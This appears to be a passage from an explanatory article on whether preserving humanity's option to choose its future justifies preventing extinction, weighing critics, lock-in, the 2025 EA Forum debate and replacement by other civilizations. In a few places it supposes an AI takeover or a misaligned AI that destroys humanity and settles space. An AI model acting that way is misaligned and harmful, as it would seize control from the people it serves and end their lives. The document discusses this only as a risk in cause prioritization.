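Another commenter on Oswald-Drummond's post argues that option value depends on who chooses. The option value argument works best when a person is keeping her own options open, and even then her ideals may change. Humanity is a very different agent from any one person, and the commenter worries that even a reflective civilization might accept a risk of enormous suffering for the sake of enormous benefits, endorse harsh retribution, or severely punish people outside its own group. More reflection would not necessarily remove these attitudes, since some people hold them as considered moral views.

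Brauner and Grosse-Holz are less worried about differences in values. They think it very unlikely that future people would want exactly the opposite of what we would want on reflection, and much more likely that their aims would partly overlap with ours or be unrelated to them. Partial overlap may be enough. If we care about only one thing, and our descendants care equally about it and two others, they might still achieve more of it than we would because they would know so much more. But this assumes that the other two aims don't interfere with ours. People who cared as much as we do about reducing suffering, but also cared about spreading wild nature to other planets, might increase suffering overall.

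*The Future Might Not Be So Great* calls the option value argument circular because pessimists expect humanity to use its options badly, and the argument assumes that humanity will use them well. The objection is fair if the pessimism is about human behaviour, but someone who trusts later people and is unsure only about ethics can use the argument without assuming anything they doubt. The essay also describes two situations in which the option would be worth more. If extinction were likely very soon, the people who prevented it might have substantial control over what happened next. The option would also be worth more to someone who trusts humans but expects nonhuman forces, such as evolution or aliens, to cause most future harm.

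### How much option value is left

None of the critics thinks option value is zero. Gloor argues that some remains even on a downside-focused view, partly because there may still be serious risks to reduce after a long reflection, a proposed period in which a secure humanity works out what it should aim for before doing anything irreversible. Our descendants may also discover something that changes how we should think about those risks, for instance that failing to act could allow more suffering than we realized.

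Gloor's remaining, less obvious reason is that if people come to believe that creating happy lives is good, they will probably put more effort into creating them, so the future will be better by that view's standards than it looks now. In MacAskill's example, this would increase the value of the good future. If that value doubled, q would have to exceed only 0.5 instead of 0.75. But the example can just as easily be adjusted the other way. If the bad future were ten times as bad as the good one was good, q would have to exceed 0.975, and a strongly downside-focused person might think even that was too generous. Gloor concludes that option value makes preventing extinction quite a bit more important, and becomes highly relevant once a person has a reasonably large credence in views that value creating good things. At small credences, it is not enough to make preventing extinction a top priority.

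The option value argument matters most to people who are roughly midway between optimism and pessimism about the future, whose doubts are mainly about ethics, and who think later people will be reasonable. Optimists already favour survival, and confident pessimists need more assurance about their descendants than the evidence can provide.

None of this implies that people should welcome extinction. Oswald-Drummond explicitly rejects the idea that we should consider increasing extinction risk, and recommends putting some effort into making the future better if humanity survives. Aldred (2024), in *Long Reflection Reading List*, recommends Oswald-Drummond's post and Gloor's essay as reading on how to avoid worst-case futures. Efforts to improve the future could raise q directly, for example by making people in a bad future more likely to notice what was wrong and be able to agree on a response.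 In MacAskill's example, raising q from 0.5 to 0.8 would turn survival from a loss of 4×10¹³ into a gain of 8×10¹².

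## Whether it favours preventing extinction or preserving the ability to choose

If the reason for preventing extinction is to let later people choose, the same reason applies to preventing lock-in. Humanity could survive and still lose the ability to choose through a permanent tyranny, an AI takeover or a premature rush into space.

In *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, DiGiovanni concludes from this that option value does not specifically favour preventing extinction. Typical human values no longer control the future if humans die out, but they also tend not to control futures that contain s-risks. DiGiovanni adds that preventing AI systems from causing s-risks may be easier than preventing them from wanting to disempower humans at all, in which case option value need not favour working on extinction risks from AI. This last step depends on a consideration other than option value,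 because making a cruel AI ruler harmless would reduce suffering without restoring anyone's ability to choose.

MacAskill's extinction example can show how the risks of extinction and lock-in compare. Suppose people will discover whether new lives are good and act on the answer, unless lock-in happens first and humanity continues whatever the answer is. For the pessimist, survival is worth 4×10¹³ with no risk of lock-in and −1.2×10¹⁴ if lock-in is certain, so she should prefer survival to extinction only if the chance of lock-in is below 25%. The table assumes a 10% chance of lock-in if humanity survives, and shows the value of reducing each risk by one percentage point.

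| | Extinction | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimist (0.8 that new lives are bad) | 2.4×10¹¹ | 1.6×10¹² |
| Optimist (0.8 that new lives are good) | 1.56×10¹² | 4×10¹¹ |

The pessimist gains almost seven times as much from reducing the risk of lock-in as from reducing the risk of extinction, while the optimist gains about four times as much from reducing the risk of extinction. Many of the people the option value argument is meant to persuade may therefore have more reason to worry about lock-in. These figures are based on the assumption that lock-in only removes the ability to stop. A cruel tyranny would also make the future worse, so preventing it would be worth more. The figures also don't account for how hard each risk is to reduce.

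### The 2025 debate

During the EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* (2025), users of this effective altruism discussion site voted on a similar choice. The question was whether it is better, on the margin, to work on "reducing the chance of our extinction" or on "increasing the value of futures where we survive". "Our" referred to all intelligent life originating on Earth, so if an AI killed every human and built its own civilization, that would not necessarily count as extinction. MacAskill pointed out that most work on AI safety therefore counted as increasing the value of futures where we survive. At least one voter ignored the definition, and others found it confusing, so the votes are poor evidence of how people rank human extinction against lock-in.

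In the comments on the forum's *Discussion Thread*, one voter called extinction "the ultimate form of lock-in", since survivors have more opportunities to improve the future. Another was uncomfortable with shaping the future beyond making sure there is one, because visions that seemed unobjectionable a century ago would probably look bad today. A voter on the other side thought preserving options probably wasn't enough, because people may overlook better futures if nobody is thinking about how to bring them about. Someone who favoured dealing with extinction first conceded that the arrival of superintelligent AI might lock in humanity's values at the same time as it threatened our survival. There would then be no safe later period in which to work on values.

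The likelihood of lock-in was a central question in Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), a written discussion held the same week. Mogensen argued that extinction is permanent, whereas the effects of trying to improve values or institutions tend to fade over time unless something locks them in. MacAskill replied that he thought lock-in this century was quite a bit more likely than extinction. He said it could happen if AI enforced institutions indefinitely, perhaps under rulers made immortal by technology, or if settled star systems proved easy to defend. Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction is at least as likely, though he had not thought about it much.

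Tyler John, an AI researcher and grantmaker, doubted that we can leave the future to our descendants. He supposed that the best attainable future is 1,000 times as good as the one we should expect by default, and inferred that our descendants would not be very good at making the most of the future. Greg Colbourn, a campaigner for a pause in AI development, asked why preventing extinction now would mean losing the potential for that better future forever. John's inference depends on his starting figure, which already reflects a low opinion of what our descendants will do.

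### Keeping options open in practice

MacAskill made more concrete proposals later that year in *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), an essay published by Forethought, the research organization where he works. It lists four ways to avoid forcing civilization onto a single path: preventing autocracy, delaying decisions about space, making new global institutions explicitly temporary, and slowing the "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid AI progress driven by AI itself. MacAskill warns that he has not examined the ideas in depth and expects many to prove misguided or even harmful.

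Space matters to MacAskill because almost all the resources that anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system, so how people divide them could shape the future for a very long time. Even within the solar system, a country that captured much of the sun's energy could outgrow its rivals without fighting them, because the sun produces about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. MacAskill suggests adding a clause to new laws or treaties that would make travel beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement. Few people expect such travel soon, so he thinks the clause might meet little resistance.

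Temporary commitments have a long history. Thomas Jefferson argued that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. Intelsat, the multilateral project that built the first global communications satellite network, began under interim agreements. Its members started negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought them into force four years later. MacAskill thinks this approach especially suits questions we are not yet wise enough to settle, such as what rights AI systems should have.

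These measures can conflict. A country with a large lead in AI could slow down without being overtaken, but MacAskill warns that concentrating power in one place makes autocracy more likely. He therefore prefers a lead in which several companies or a coalition of democracies share the power.

The series is mostly about making good futures better. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse, who co-wrote some of the essays, explained that they leave out negative futures to keep the argument focused, not because such futures are unimportant or very unlikely. The series therefore does not try to answer pessimists, although they have their own reasons to support the measures that keep options open.

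### The long reflection

The long reflection is a more ambitious proposal for using the option. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes MacAskill as saying that it would be worth spending many centuries on this reflection before locking in any values or spreading across the stars. More recently he has used the word "viatopia", which *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* describes as a temporary state from which society can guide itself towards a near-best future. Forethought published his essay on the idea in January 2026.

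It is hard to see how the whole world would wait centuries before settling other star systems. An authority strong enough to stop every group that wanted to leave early might itself become a permanent tyranny.

People might also reflect for centuries without agreeing. In Tremlett's symposium, MacAskill said he was fairly sceptical that people would all come to hold the correct moral views and be motivated to act on them. Michael St Jules, an independent researcher who does not believe in objective moral truths, expected people to agree that needless suffering is bad but guessed that they would still disagree about population ethics. This is a serious problem for the option value argument, because population ethics is one of the main subjects the pessimist hopes later people will settle. Another participant was more hopeful, arguing that some moral disagreement comes from ignorance or poor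 reasoning, and that very rational people might give more weight to each other's intuitions.

Agreement could be worse than disagreement if people agreed on the wrong thing. Tremlett wondered whether beliefs whose holders must reject rival beliefs and spread their own might crowd out more tolerant ones. A commenter on *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* imagined machines whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips, but which first reflect at length on whether to make them green or blue. Such reflection would not reassure anyone else, because reflection helps only if people are willing to question the values they started with.

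### What might replace humanity

The calculations so far have set the value of extinction at zero, which assumes that nothing good or bad would happen afterwards. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think the universe may not stay empty. A new intelligent species on Earth or extraterrestrials could settle the region that humans would have occupied. A misaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with ours) that destroyed humanity would probably settle space itself.

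Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect a human future to be closer to what we would want on reflection than a future under a civilization that replaced us, because our values partly depend on human culture and the structure of the human brain. They imagine Ana, who expects a human future to be bad, and Chris, who expects it to be good. Ana should expect a replacement civilization to be even worse, which gives her a reason to prevent human extinction. The possibility of replacement could strengthen Chris's case for preventing extinction if he thinks the replacement would be bad, or weaken it if he thinks the replacement would be good but less so than a human future.

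In MacAskill's example, survival is worth −4×10¹³ to the pessimist if people would stop half of the bad futures. Suppose extinction might lead to an equally large civilization that would stop none of them, worth −1.2×10¹⁴. She should prefer human survival if the chance of such a replacement exceeds one in three. This reason to prefer survival is separate from option value, since it would apply even if humans never learned anything, as long as they did less harm than their replacements.

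The strength of this reason depends on how humanity ends. Replacement is likely after an AI takeover but less likely after an engineered pandemic. Mogensen finds it reasonably plausible that evolution would not produce another species with a technological culture like ours. If so, a pandemic that killed every human might permanently end intelligent life on Earth. A pessimist who accepts this has a much stronger reason to prevent a takeover by a misaligned AI than to prevent a deadly pandemic, at least as far as the long-term future is concerned.

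Maxime Riché, who wrote several essays for the debate week, argued that optimists overrate the importance of preventing extinction because aliens might replace us. If other civilizations would claim most of the resources humanity left behind, and would do about as much good with them, the value of preventing extinction might fall by 75–90%. He acknowledged that the assumption about resources may be quite wrong under causal decision theory, in which only the effects of our actions matter. It is more plausible under evidential decision theory, in which what our choices indicate about similar agents elsewhere also matters. MacAskill was sympathetic but thought the value would fall by a factor of ten at most. He also doubted that we should expect aliens to do as much good as humans, because we can act now to make our own civilization better or worse than average.

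Brauner and Grosse-Holz also mention a possibility they call highly speculative. The universe may already contain suffering that humans could relieve if they survived. Even a strongly downside-focused person would then have some reason to want humans to survive.

### Deep uncertainty

*Axiological Cluelessness* (2025), a preprint, cites Philip Tetlock's finding that the accuracy of expert political and economic predictions declined towards chance five years out, but well-known estimates of the value of humanity's future cover at least 100 million years. The preprint argues that someone completely ignorant about such a distant future should think good and bad outcomes equally likely, which makes the future's expected value zero. Preventing extinction is then worth roughly as much as saving the people who would have died in the catastrophe.

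That estimate leaves out the ability to change course. In MacAskill's example, someone with a credence of 0.5 that new lives are good would value survival at zero if nobody could ever stop a future, good or bad. If people would stop half of the bad futures and none of the good ones, survival would be worth 5×10¹³. The option value argument can therefore be strong even for someone who has no idea whether the future will be good, provided that people are more likely to stop a bad future than a good one. If they are equally likely to stop either, survival is again worth nothing.

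A more radical objection is that we lack good grounds for expecting even this. In 2025 DiGiovanni published a sequence of posts on "unawareness", the fact that we have not thought of many possible consequences of our actions. In one of these posts, DiGiovanni argues that existing approaches to choosing between causes are not robust to this problem. On this view, giving our descendants more power to shape the future could do enormous good or enormous harm, and weighing the two relies on arbitrary judgement calls.

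A person who accepts the objection may be unable to settle on a single probability that new lives are good. Suppose she can say only that it is between 0.2 and 0.8. If people would stop half of the bad futures, the value of survival ranges from −4×10¹³ to 1.4×10¹⁴, so she cannot say whether it is better than extinction. If they would stop more than three-quarters of the bad futures, survival is better at every probability in her range. But she may be just as unsure what share of the bad futures people would stop.

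One could respond that the argument is about preserving humanity's ability to solve problems, whatever happens to total welfare. This avoids the difficulty only if that ability is valuable in itself. Someone who cares impartially about all sentient beings will want to know whether people would use it to help those beings.

A better reply is that our descendants' choices would probably overlap somewhat with what we would want. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect this because future people who care about moral reflection would have more time for it than we do, more developed philosophy, and perhaps technology that let them experience what other beings feel. Someone who rejects this needs to explain why learning more and thinking longer would not make people even slightly more likely to be right, since we all assume they do when we think before acting.

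The reply gives a reason to expect later people to choose better than chance, but not necessarily well enough to satisfy a pessimist. It also assumes they will reflect at all.

DiGiovanni's guide considers two narrower strategies that might be less vulnerable to the problem and that depend less on trusting whoever is in charge. One is to avoid very long-lasting states that would make s-risks more likely. This requires predicting only the fairly near-term events that lead to those states, though it may be very hard to tell which states are dangerous. The other is to put later generations in a better position to prevent s-risks, for example by promoting norms against actions that risk immense suffering.
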